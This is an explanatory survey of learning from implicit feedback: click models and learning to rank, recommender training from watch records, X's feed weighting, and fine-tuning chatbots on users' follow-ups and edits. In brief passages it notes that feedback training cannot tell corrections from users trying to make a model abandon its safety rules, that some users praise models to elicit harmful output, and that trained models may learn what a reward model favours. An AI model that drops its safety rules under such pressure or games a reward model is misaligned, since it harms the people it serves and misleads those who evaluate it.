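Most evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks. In 2022 researchers released a large set of real clicks from the Chinese search engine Baidu. It covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions and includes experts' relevance grades for about 7,000 queries. In the researchers' tests, four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. But Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, noticed that a random order scored higher than all these models. They cleaned the data, trained a better language model to represent the text, and repeated the comparison.

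The table gives some of their results for the top ten pages. The measure is DCG, which is NDCG before dividing by the best possible score.

| Method | DCG |
|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 |
| Predicting clicks page by page, raw clicks | 7.55 |
| The same with inverse-propensity weighting | 7.44 |
| Training on whole lists, raw clicks | 7.84 |
| The same with inverse-propensity weighting | 7.89 |
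| LambdaRank, raw clicks | 8.23 |
| BM25, a word-matching formula that uses no clicks | 9.54 |

The choice of loss function mattered much more than the correction. BM25, which dates from the 1990s, beat every model trained on clicks, including models that had its score as an input. The corrections still improved the models' predictions of clicks. Results were more erratic when the researchers trained the language model itself with a correction. When they trained it on whole lists, weighting lowered its score from 8.48 to 7.45.

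Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Four estimation methods all found a strong and similar position bias, which rules out a lack of position bias as the cause. Their agreement also makes it unlikely that relevance and position were inseparable in these data. A more plausible cause is that the models trained on pages from Baidu's top ten, while the experts also graded pages from much further down, which were probably less relevant. The experts may also have valued different pages than users did.

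If so, the corrections may have recovered what users wanted without this test showing it. But the results show that a model can get better at predicting clicks without getting better at ranking by experts' standards. Interleaving would test users' preferences more directly. The 2016 experiment used it and favoured weighting, but involved only a few hundred searches on one specialised site.

### When an AI-written answer comes first

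Search engines now often show an answer written by a language model above the results. Someone who only wanted a fact may read the answer and leave without clicking. In the examination model, this adds a third factor, the chance that the user still wants to open a page after reading the answer. If this chance were the same for every result, the corrected estimates would keep their order and only become noisier. With a quarter as many clicks, the relative error would roughly double.

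The chance probably differs between results, though. Suppose the first result in the earlier example is a hotel's booking page and the second is a page of facts about the hotel. If the AI answer satisfies 10% of the people who would have clicked on the first and 80% of those who would have clicked on the second, the click rates fall from 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.18 and 0.03. Correcting for position gives 0.18 and 0.06, so the booking page now seems three times as relevant as the facts page, which previously seemed more relevant. The new order is right for choosing which links to show below the answer, but wrong for choosing which pages the language model should read to write it.

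The AI answer also pushes the results down the screen, so the engine's earlier estimates of how likely users are to look at each result may no longer hold. Searches without clicks become harder to interpret. In the second phase of the Cornell study, about 40% of searches had no clicks, and a new search on the same question was good evidence that the results had failed. When an AI answer is present and the user neither clicks nor searches again, the answer may have been good, or the user may have given up or believed something false.

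Interleaving can still compare two lists of links below the same answer, although it needs more searches to collect enough clicks. It can't show which of two answers is better, because people can read an answer without clicking.

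## Learning from records that contain only what people chose

A search engine can log both the results it showed and the clicks. Many other records contain only the choices. A shop records what each customer bought, and a television service records what each household watched, but they may not record what else people saw and turned down. Researchers call such records positive-only data.

Here is how many times four users of a film service have watched each of five films:

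| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D | Film E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Carla | | 1 | 1 | | |
| Dan | | | | 2 | |

An empty cell can mean several things. Ana may have disliked the trailer for film C, may never have heard of film D, and may be planning to watch film E next week.

When records contain only what people chose, every filled cell is a sign that someone liked an item. A program that ignored the empty cells could therefore fit the data perfectly by predicting that everyone likes everything. With star ratings, a program can ignore the empty cells because the ratings include low ones.

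### Empty cells as weak negatives

Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), describe a method they developed for recommending television shows. It turns each cell into two numbers. The preference p(u, i) is 1 if user u has watched item i and 0 if not. The confidence is

c(u, i) = 1 + α · r(u, i),

where r is the number of viewings, so someone who watched 70% of a show has r = 0.7. The researchers found that α = 40 worked well. Ana's three viewings of film A then have a weight of 121, a single viewing has a weight of 41, and an empty cell has a weight of 1.

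The program gives each user a vector x and each film a vector y, usually with 20 to 200 numbers, and predicts the preference from their dot product. Training minimises

Σ c(u, i) · (p(u, i) − x(u) · y(i))² + λ · (Σ ‖x(u)‖² + Σ ‖y(i)‖²),

where the first sum includes the empty cells. This is confidence-weighted matrix factorisation. The vectors are too short to store every cell separately, so the program has to use patterns that users share. Ana and Ben both watched film A, which tends to make their vectors similar and raises Ana's prediction for film C, which Ben also watched.

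According to Hu and colleagues, a high count means more confidence, not a stronger preference. A person may watch her favourite film once and a fairly good series every week. But the weights still affect which film the program recommends. Suppose 100 users are so similar that the program makes the same prediction for all of them. Without the λ penalty, the best prediction is the weighted average of their preferences. If five users watched one film once each, the prediction is 205 / (205 + 95), or 0.68. If four watched another film three times each, it is 484 / (484 + 96), or 0.83. The second film ranks higher although fewer people chose it.

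With many users and films, the sum can have billions of terms, so Hu and colleagues alternate between two easier problems. If the film vectors are fixed, an exact formula gives the best vector for each user, as in linear regression. The program then fixes the user vectors and solves for the films in the same way. It repeats both steps about ten times. When solving for the users, it first does the calculation they all share, as if every cell had a weight of 1, and then corrects it for the few films each user watched. The running time therefore grows linearly with the number of filled cells.

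### Chosen films over unchosen ones

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) object in *BPR* to giving every empty cell a target of 0. The program will later have to rank these same cells, and a model flexible enough to fit the table exactly would predict 0 for all of them. Only restrictions such as short vectors and the λ penalty prevent this.

Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, assumes that a user prefers each item she chose to each item she didn't choose. Ana's row gives six comparisons: A over C, D and E, and B over C, D and E. It gives none between A and B, or among C, D and E. If s(u, i) is the dot product of the two vectors, the loss is

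−Σ ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)) + λ · ‖Θ‖²,

where the sum covers every user u, chosen item i and unchosen item j, and Θ stands for all the numbers in the vectors.

The first part is the negative log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model, with separate scores for each user. But Ana never compared B with E, so that "win" is an assumption. Her chosen films also win every comparison with her unchosen ones, so her own data doesn't limit the gaps between their scores, as with the wine that never lost. The penalty and the vectors she shares with other users have to limit them.

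#### One update

The program draws a user, a chosen film and an unchosen film at random. Suppose it draws Ana, B and C, and the vectors are (1, 0.5) for Ana, (0.2, 0.4) for B and (0.6, 0) for C. The scores are 0.4 for B and 0.6 for C, so the model gives only a 45% chance that Ana prefers B. With a step size of 0.1, the update is 0.1 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.055 times the following changes:

- B's vector moves in the direction of Ana's vector.
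- C's vector moves in the opposite direction.
- Ana's vector moves in the direction of B's vector minus C's.

The new scores are 0.47 for B and 0.52 for C, so C's lead has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.05. The change to C's vector also changes the predictions for everyone else. This example leaves out the penalty, which would also shrink the vectors slightly. The update rule printed in the paper mistakenly adds the penalty term instead of subtracting it.

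Working through the data user by user slows learning because the program makes many updates in a row for the same user and film. Drawing triples at random avoids this, and a fraction of the possible triples is then often enough.

Rendle and colleagues show that the loss approximates AUC, a standard measure of the share of chosen–unchosen pairs that the program puts in the right order. Like RankNet's loss, this loss counts mistakes at the bottom of the list as much as mistakes at the top.

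### Which unchosen films to sample

The original method draws all of a user's unchosen films with equal probability. This step is called negative sampling, and changing the probabilities changes what the program learns. A result by Pukdee and colleagues implies that if winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, an item's fitted score is the logarithm of its probability among winners divided by its probability among losers. Here the winners are the films a given kind of user watches, and the developer chooses the distribution of the losers. The result holds approximately if each user has watched only a small part of the catalogue.

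Suppose a blockbuster accounts for 20% of all viewings and a documentary for 1%. Among people with Ana's taste, the figures are 24% and 4%.

| How the program draws unchosen films | Blockbuster | Documentary | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 24 | 4 | Blockbuster |
| In proportion to popularity | 24/20 = 1.2 | 4/1 = 4 | Documentary |

The program learns what Ana is likely to watch from uniform sampling, and how her taste differs from the average from sampling by popularity. A company that wants to predict her next choice needs uniform sampling, or has to add the effect of popularity back afterwards. Sampling by popularity may be better for helping her find films she wouldn't otherwise hear about.

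Developers can also sample unchosen films that the model scores highly. If the chosen film's score leads by 5, the update is only 0.7% of its maximum size, so most randomly drawn films change the model very little. High-scoring films change it more, but they are also the ones Ana would be most likely to enjoy if she knew about them, so sampling them too often can lower the scores of the best recommendations.

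### Older methods with better tuning

*Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) attributes the popularity of pairwise ranking to its good results in recommending short lists of items. Rendle and colleagues reported that their pairwise method beat the standard ways of training the same models. But the results of such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers tune the older method's settings, such as α, λ and vector length.

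Many later improvements disappeared when researchers tuned the baselines properly. In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural recommenders from leading conferences. They succeeded with seven, and simple methods often beat six of those. Neural collaborative filtering, a well-known method, had replaced the dot product with a neural network, but Rendle and other colleagues found in 2020 that a well-tuned dot product did better. They later retuned Hu and colleagues' method on four benchmarks where it had seemed weak, and it beat every other method in at least half of the comparisons.

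A new method's lead over an old one is therefore weak evidence that it is better, unless both were tuned similarly. Even then, these benchmarks test whether a program can predict recorded choices, which depend partly on what people happened to see.

### Not seen or not wanted

Exposure models use the same idea as the examination model for search results: a person chooses an item with probability e · r, where e is the chance of seeing it and r is the chance of choosing it once seen. If there was no choice, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person saw the item anyway:

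e · (1 − r) / (1 − e · r).

Suppose the program estimates that Ana has a 30% chance of choosing each of two films if she sees it listed. She had a 90% chance of seeing the first, which was on the home page, and a 2% chance of seeing the second, which was deep in the catalogue. If she watched neither, the probability that she saw the first and turned it down is 86%, and for the second it is 1.4%. An exposure model can use these probabilities to weight the empty cells, whereas Hu and colleagues give every empty cell the same weight.

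Estimating e is difficult because choices alone can't separate it from r, just as ordinary click logs may not separate relevance from position. The best solution is to log what the service displayed, although that doesn't prove that anyone looked at it.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, try to correct for exposure using an online wine retailer's purchase records. They group wines by region, grape and price, and treat a customer who bought one kind but not another as preferring the first. They then use inverse-propensity weighting, multiplying each comparison by 1 / (π₁ · π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the estimated chances that a customer considers each kind.

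Their recommendations were better than a ranking by popularity, especially for wines the customer had never bought. But popularity is an easy benchmark to beat, and the correction is doubtful. Chen and colleagues estimate π from how often a pair appears in the comparison data, but a pair appears there only if a customer bought exactly one of the two. A kind of wine that everyone noticed and nobody liked would therefore look like one that few people noticed, so the weights may remove some real differences in taste along with the differences in exposure.

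### Feedback loops and random exploration

The problem gets worse when a recommender trains on choices among its own recommendations. Suppose a service recommends one of two films, A or B, to each of 200 visitors a day. A visitor has a 10% chance of watching A if it is recommended and a 12% chance of watching B, but the service doesn't know this. On the first day it recommends each film to 100 people. By chance, 11 watch A and 8 watch B. From then on it recommends the film with the higher observed success rate.

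| Typical totals after 30 days | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Times recommended | 5,900 | 100 |
| Times watched | 591 | 8 |
| Success rate | 10% | 8% |

A's rate settles near its true value, which is still above the 8% that B got by bad luck. The service therefore never shows B again, and more data doesn't correct the mistake.

This service divides viewings by recommendations. If it kept only the viewings, B would look much worse. Assuming nobody watched both films, a pairwise method trained on those records would count 591 people as choosing A over B and 8 as choosing B over A. For a group of identical users, the fitted score gap would be ln(591/8), or about 4.3 in A's favour, although B is the better film.

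Random exploration breaks the loop. Suppose the service picks the film at random for 10% of visitors, so that about ten people a day see B. On average, B's observed success rate overtakes A's after about 11 more days, and the service switches to B. Even if B's true rate were only 5%, showing it to ten people a day instead of A would lose only one viewing every two days.

When a service explores, it also knows the exact probability with which it showed each film, so it can use those probabilities for inverse-propensity weighting instead of guessing them. But in a catalogue with millions of items, most random picks would be poor, so services usually explore among items that already look promising.

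### How X ranks its feed

Large recommenders now predict many kinds of reaction instead of a single preference. The social network X (2026) has documented its "For You" feed in unusual detail. The feed works in two stages. The first finds candidate posts, partly by taking the dot product of a vector for the user and a vector for each post. Hu and colleagues also used the dot product, but here neural networks calculate the vectors. In the second stage, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, uses the user's recent activity to predict how likely that user is to react to each candidate in various ways.

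The documentation from May 2026 lists 15 predicted actions, including likes, replies, blocks and reports. The feed ranks posts by

score = Σ weight × P(action).

X published the weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code, counts about sixty predictions, including how long the user will spend looking at the post, which is weighted at 0.004 per second.

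Here is how some of the weights would apply to two posts with invented probabilities:

| Prediction | Weight | Holiday photo | Political argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 4% |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | 0.04% |
| Score | | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The argument ranks higher, although this user is less likely to like it and eight times as likely to report it.

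Antipov explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has received. Some readers of the code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes (234 / 0.5). Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to have any effect. X also counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, which makes it harder for a group to lower a post's ranking by sharing its link and reporting it together. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that such reports could still affect other parts of the system.

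The model learns the probabilities from behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. No amount of data on likes and replies can show that a reply is worth ten likes. X raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow each other, which is a decision about what kind of feed to build.

Viewing time is a particularly ambiguous signal. Hu and colleagues noted that a television may be on while the viewer is asleep, or stay on the same channel after the show she wanted has ended. On a social network, people may also stare at things they wouldn't choose to see. For that reason, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* says it is good that an earlier version of the formula apparently didn't predict whether users would pause on a post. In the 2026 weights, ten seconds of predicted viewing count as much as an 8% chance of a like. A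 Stanford-led study from August 2026 found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

The published weights may already be out of date. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that X would rely less on likes, reposts and replies. Outsiders also can't verify that the site runs the released code, as several readers noted in comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

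X also has a limited form of exploration. The August code can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around 15th or 16th place in a feed. An optional mode, off by default, chooses this post by randomly drawing a plausible like rate for each candidate and picking the post with the highest rate. Posts with little data have a wide range of plausible rates, so they are sometimes chosen.

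## Learning from follow-up messages, edits and reading behaviour

Chatbot users leave few clicks to learn from and rarely rate answers. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users who give explicit feedback at 1% to 3%. But users often send another message, edit the text they got, or scroll back to reread part of it, and all of these actions are evidence of how good the answer was.

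### Kinds of follow-up

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of message | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% | "Write to the owner of the flat and ask if it is free in May" |
| New request | 40.4% | "What should I pack for Lisbon?" |
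| Retry with feedback | 26.5% | "Shorter, please, and mention the dog" |
| Retry without feedback | 4.8% | The same request again |
| Praise | 1.25% | "Perfect, thanks" |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise by 21 to 1. Satisfied people usually go on to their next request or leave, so this ratio doesn't mean that most answers fail. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of user messages are retries with feedback.

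*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides negative feedback into four kinds. The user may rephrase the request, say that the answer is wrong, say how to correct it, or ask for something that was missing. A correction is more informative than a bare complaint because it shows what a better answer would contain, not only that the last one failed.

These shares are rough because a language model assigned the labels. In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback.

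The shares also depend on the chatbot and the setting. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to do tasks of their own choice with one of 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only 2.9% of their messages were retries, while 57% built on an earlier answer. Newer models probably give people fewer reasons to retry. But the two studies also sorted messages differently, so a request for more detail could count as a retry in one and an extension in the other.

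### Rewriting the failed answer

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples asks for a message to the owner of a flat, gets four paragraphs, and replies "Shorter, please". Jin and colleagues show a language model the request, the long answer and her reply, and have it rewrite the answer. They treat the rewrite as preferred to the original in a pairwise comparison, and train on it with DPO so that the model learns to write the short version straight away. The training input also includes a summary of what she seems to like, which a language model writes from her earlier conversations.

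To find out how much the feedback contributes, the researchers also trained a model on rewrites that another run of the same model produced from scratch, without seeing the old answer or the user's reply. All the models started as Llama 3.1 8B. The "WildChat users" column shows how often OpenAI's o3, acting as judge, preferred the model's answer to ChatGPT's original one.

| | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
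|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites that use the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came without the feedback. Using it added 5.7 points on the test that takes each user's history into account, but about one point or less on the two standard benchmarks.

The results also depend heavily on a separate reward model, which discards rewrites that it scores below the original, along with other low-quality pairs. Without this filtering, the gain on the WildChat test was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The language model may therefore be learning what the reward model scores highly as much as what users prefer.

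Another complication is that the users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, which Jin and colleagues didn't want to train on. The researchers had Llama write new answers to fit the conversations, so a user who wrote "Shorter, please" had never seen the answer that the rewrite was supposed to improve.

The researchers also tried the method on mathematics, where the feedback only pointed to the step with the mistake. Average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback came from a program that simulated users.

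### Training on dissatisfaction alone

Wang and colleagues based their method, DRIFT, on the observation that dissatisfaction is more common than satisfaction. In WildFeedback, a dataset built from WildChat, GPT-4 found dissatisfied users in about 12% of conversations and satisfied ones in 5%. In each round, DRIFT treats the answer that disappointed the user as rejected and a new answer from the model in training as preferred. The model is given the user's complaint when it writes the new answer, although leaving the complaint out made little difference. After a round of DPO, the improved model writes new preferred answers for the next round.

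The researchers assume that a new answer is usually better than the one the user complained about, but nobody checks this for each pair. Before the first round, the researchers also train on 491 pairs in which a real user was dissatisfied with one answer and satisfied with a revision.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but only from 39.7% to 42.7% when corrected for answer length. An older method called SPIN, which treats the answers that satisfied users as preferred and the model's own as rejected, lowered the WildBench score to 37.9. The answers that satisfied users came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the newer model may have learned to imitate weaker answers.

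For the same reason, it is hard to credit DRIFT's gains to users' complaints. The rejected answers all came from ChatGPT and the preferred ones from Qwen, so training could lower the loss just by moving away from ChatGPT's style. The researchers also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, which has scores from GPT-4 instead of complaints from users. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 55.1 on WildBench before training, and its best scores after training were 59.3 with this data and 58.4 with real complaints. Real complaints may help, but this experiment doesn't show that they are necessary.

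### Comparing probabilities with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the follow-up without generating another answer. Let x be the conversation up to and including the request, y the answer, and o the user's next message. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the i-th token of the answer, the training signal is

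Aᵢ = ln [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)].

Both probabilities come from the same model, but the prompt for the top one also contains the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide. Training makes a token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The researchers call this self-distillation, because the model learns from a version of itself that has the user's next message in its prompt.

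In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Given the objection, the model should still write "YES" but then stop. Suppose the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 80% to 90% and lowers that of the comma after it from 60% to 3%. Then A is 0.12 for "YES" and −3.0 for the comma, so training mainly discourages the model from continuing.

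This works only if the model uses the objection as advice on how to answer. If it instead inferred which answer had provoked the objection, the long answer would become more likely, because people make this complaint about long answers.

With this method, nobody has to sort the follow-ups beforehand. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4, the values of A for the email were close to zero, so the unrelated question had almost no effect.

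The researchers trained on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which other researchers had selected because they contained signs of feedback. They also tried 14,000 random WildChat conversations.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval (precise instructions) | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 58.1 |
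| After selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 | 7.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 62.5 |
| After selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 63.3 |
| After random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 62.4 |

The larger model improved on every measure with the selected conversations. With random conversations, its gains shrank and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6 points. The smaller model improved a lot on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on maths and coding, perhaps because it is worse at working out what a complaint implies. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise.

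The gains didn't come from copying the logged answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on those answers cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also point out that the method can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who is trying to get the model to abandon its safety rules.

### Whether the feedback is too noisy

That risk is real, because some users praise a chatbot for misbehaving. Liu and colleagues compared the prompts that led to praise with random prompts from WildChat and from LMSYS, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both datasets. In LMSYS they were also the lowest in quality, often because people were praising the model to encourage it to do something harmful, but in WildChat they were the highest in quality.

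Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to WildChat prompts, with or without seeing the user's complaint, and fine-tuned two older 7-billion-parameter models on these answers. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench, which consists of 80 short conversations written by researchers, and WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users.

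| New answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| From scratch, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, prompts that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three training sets, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests already state what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the instructions less closely.

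#### The case that judges miss the benefit

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that feedback is useful but that the usual evaluations obscure its value. For each of 1,000 real complaints, they had a model revise the original answer with and without seeing the complaint. Another model then judged whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

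| Model that revised the answer | Problem fixed, without feedback | Problem fixed, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

This comparison favours feedback by design, because the judge checked whether the new answer addressed the complaint. A revision could therefore count as a success even if the user was wrong. Agreement between the judge and human annotators was also weak (kappa of 0.24 on 63 cases). The figures are good evidence that models follow feedback, but weaker evidence that the answers improved.

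A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers inserted known errors into good answers to difficult questions, for example by replacing the right software library with a wrong one. Explaining the correction to the model raised the share of errors it fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini and from 43% to 78% for Qwen. The judge and the human annotators agreed well in this experiment (kappa 0.81). Real users often can't explain the correction, but telling the model only that something was wrong still raised the share by about 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

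The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. With inserted errors, it chose the fixed answer in 55% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions and 81% for Qwen's. With real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%. Ties counted as mistakes, so it didn't necessarily prefer the unfixed answer in all the other cases. The figures for real complaints also depend on the doubtful measure of what counts as fixed. The results for inserted errors show more clearly that a judge can miss a correction, especially when a similar model couldn't find the error by itself.

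#### Feedback for one person or for everyone

Judges' mistakes probably don't explain all of the drop that Liu and colleagues found on WildBench. The two studies also test different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues improved an answer to the request that had drawn the complaint, while Liu and colleagues trained models that then answered other people's requests.

Some feedback applies only to the user who gives it. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. This helps with her recipe, but a model that learned from it to give everyone vegan pasta would be worse for most people. When the researchers had a model sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% as applying to everyone who asked the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86% of the classifications in a sample of 165. The three results above were for feedback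 that had passed this filter or, in the case of the inserted errors, for mistakes that would matter to anyone.

This may also be why feedback helped more in Jin and colleagues' test of personal preferences than on standard benchmarks. If a model adapts to only one person, it can use both kinds of feedback. In an experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a model learned from a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, its answers beat those of the original model more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model quickly adapted. But language models played the user and judged the answers, and a real person's wishes may be harder to infer.

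### Reactions that users don't write down

All of these methods miss people who are disappointed but don't complain. In *ThoughtTrace*, participants wrote private notes about why they sent each message and what they thought of the answers. One user preparing for a conference abroad got a standard travel checklist. The user found it generic and noticed that it didn't account for the conference, but only asked for a more structured version in the next message.

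In these notes, 72% of the reactions were clearly positive, although praise is very rare in WildChat. The notes also contained 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Three leading language models predicted the reactions poorly, scoring an average of 2.5 out of 5 for how closely their predictions matched the notes, even though their input usually included the user's next message.

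The researchers then used the notes to rewrite unsatisfactory answers, as Jin, Xu and colleagues had done with follow-up messages. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on the rewrites and tested it on Arena-Hard, with a correction for style. Its score was 22.5 before training, 43.6 with rewrites based on messages and 48.1 with rewrites based on notes. The notes revealed more unsatisfactory answers than the messages did, which may explain part of the difference. People may judge answers more critically when they have to write down their reactions, so these shares may not hold for ordinary use.

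### Three ways to read an edit

When people use a language model to draft text or code, they often correct the result themselves. Suppose the woman gets a draft that begins "Dear Sir or Madam", changes this to "Hi Marco", and sends the rest as it is. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study three ways to learn from this:

- As a complete example, the edited message is the right output for her request, and the model trains to reproduce it.
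- As a comparison, the edited message is better than the draft.
- As a cost, the draft required a certain number of changes. A second model learns to predict this number for any draft, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to keep it low.

If she sends a draft unchanged, the comparison gives no information, but the draft counts as a success under the other two readings. Counting changes also ignores how much each one matters. Correcting her arrival date might take one word, while changing the tone of the whole message might take fifty.

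#### What the theory says

Let q(y′ | y) be the probability that a user who receives answer y changes it to y′, and let c(y) be the expected amount of editing that y needs. The ideal policy π\* keeps c low without moving too far from the starting model π₀. As in the derivation of DPO, it is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(−c(y)/β). Misra and colleagues assume that

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y).

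If the ideal policy is three times as likely to write y′ as y, then users change y to y′ three times as often as they change y′ to y.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from this assumption. The data can contain the pair y and y′ because the model wrote y and the user changed it to y′, or the other way round. The odds of the first case to the second are

π₀(y) · q(y′ | y) / [π₀(y′) · q(y | y′)] = exp((c(y) − c(y′)) / β),

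so the probability that y′ is the edited version is σ((c(y) − c(y′)) / β). This justifies training on edits with DPO, even though a user wrote one of the two answers.

The assumption is doubtful for plain mistakes. People correct a wrong date but hardly ever replace a right one with a wrong one, so the ratio on the left can be practically infinite. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't allow such a ratio if the starting model might write the draft and the draft needs a limited amount of editing.

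The best way to read an edit depends on how likely it is to produce the ideal answer. Suppose that, whatever the draft, a user's edit does so with probability at least γ. One round of edits reduces the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ of what it was. With γ = 0.9, at most a tenth of the distance remains, so edited answers make good complete examples. With γ = 0.1, up to nine tenths may remain, and collecting more edits of the same kind won't help.

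Comparisons don't have this limit because they only require the edit to improve the draft. But the pairs must cover the kinds of answers that a better model would write. Learning from costs is best when edits fall far short of the ideal and the pairs have poor coverage, provided the starting model already writes good answers fairly often and the cost is easy to predict.

#### A test with simulated editors

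The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, using another language model as the editor. The editor had hidden preferences, such as a respectful tone or bullet points. A thorough editor applied all of them each time, and a partial editor applied only some. After training, a thorough editor corrected 200 new answers from each model. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to answer length, so lower is better.

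| | Summaries, thorough editor in training | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Complete examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

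As the theory predicts, complete examples worked much better with thorough editors than with partial ones, and comparisons worked better than complete examples when the editor was partial. But comparisons from a thorough editor made the summaries worse than no training did. Models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and their summaries were worse even though the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring.

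Training on the sum of the two losses gave the best summaries but didn't help with emails from partial editors. The method in the last row starts by trying all three trained models on new requests, then increasingly uses the one whose answers need the least editing. It was never the best in the table but avoided very bad results. The researchers didn't test learning from costs because it was too hard to implement.

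### Mouse and eye movements

Reading behaviour might reveal preferences even when people neither reply nor edit, as dwell time can for search results. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk while they asked chatbots about topics of their choice. About ten times a second, a website logged the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking. After quality checks, the data covered 59 workers and 1,336 tasks, 695 of which involved comparing two answers side by side.

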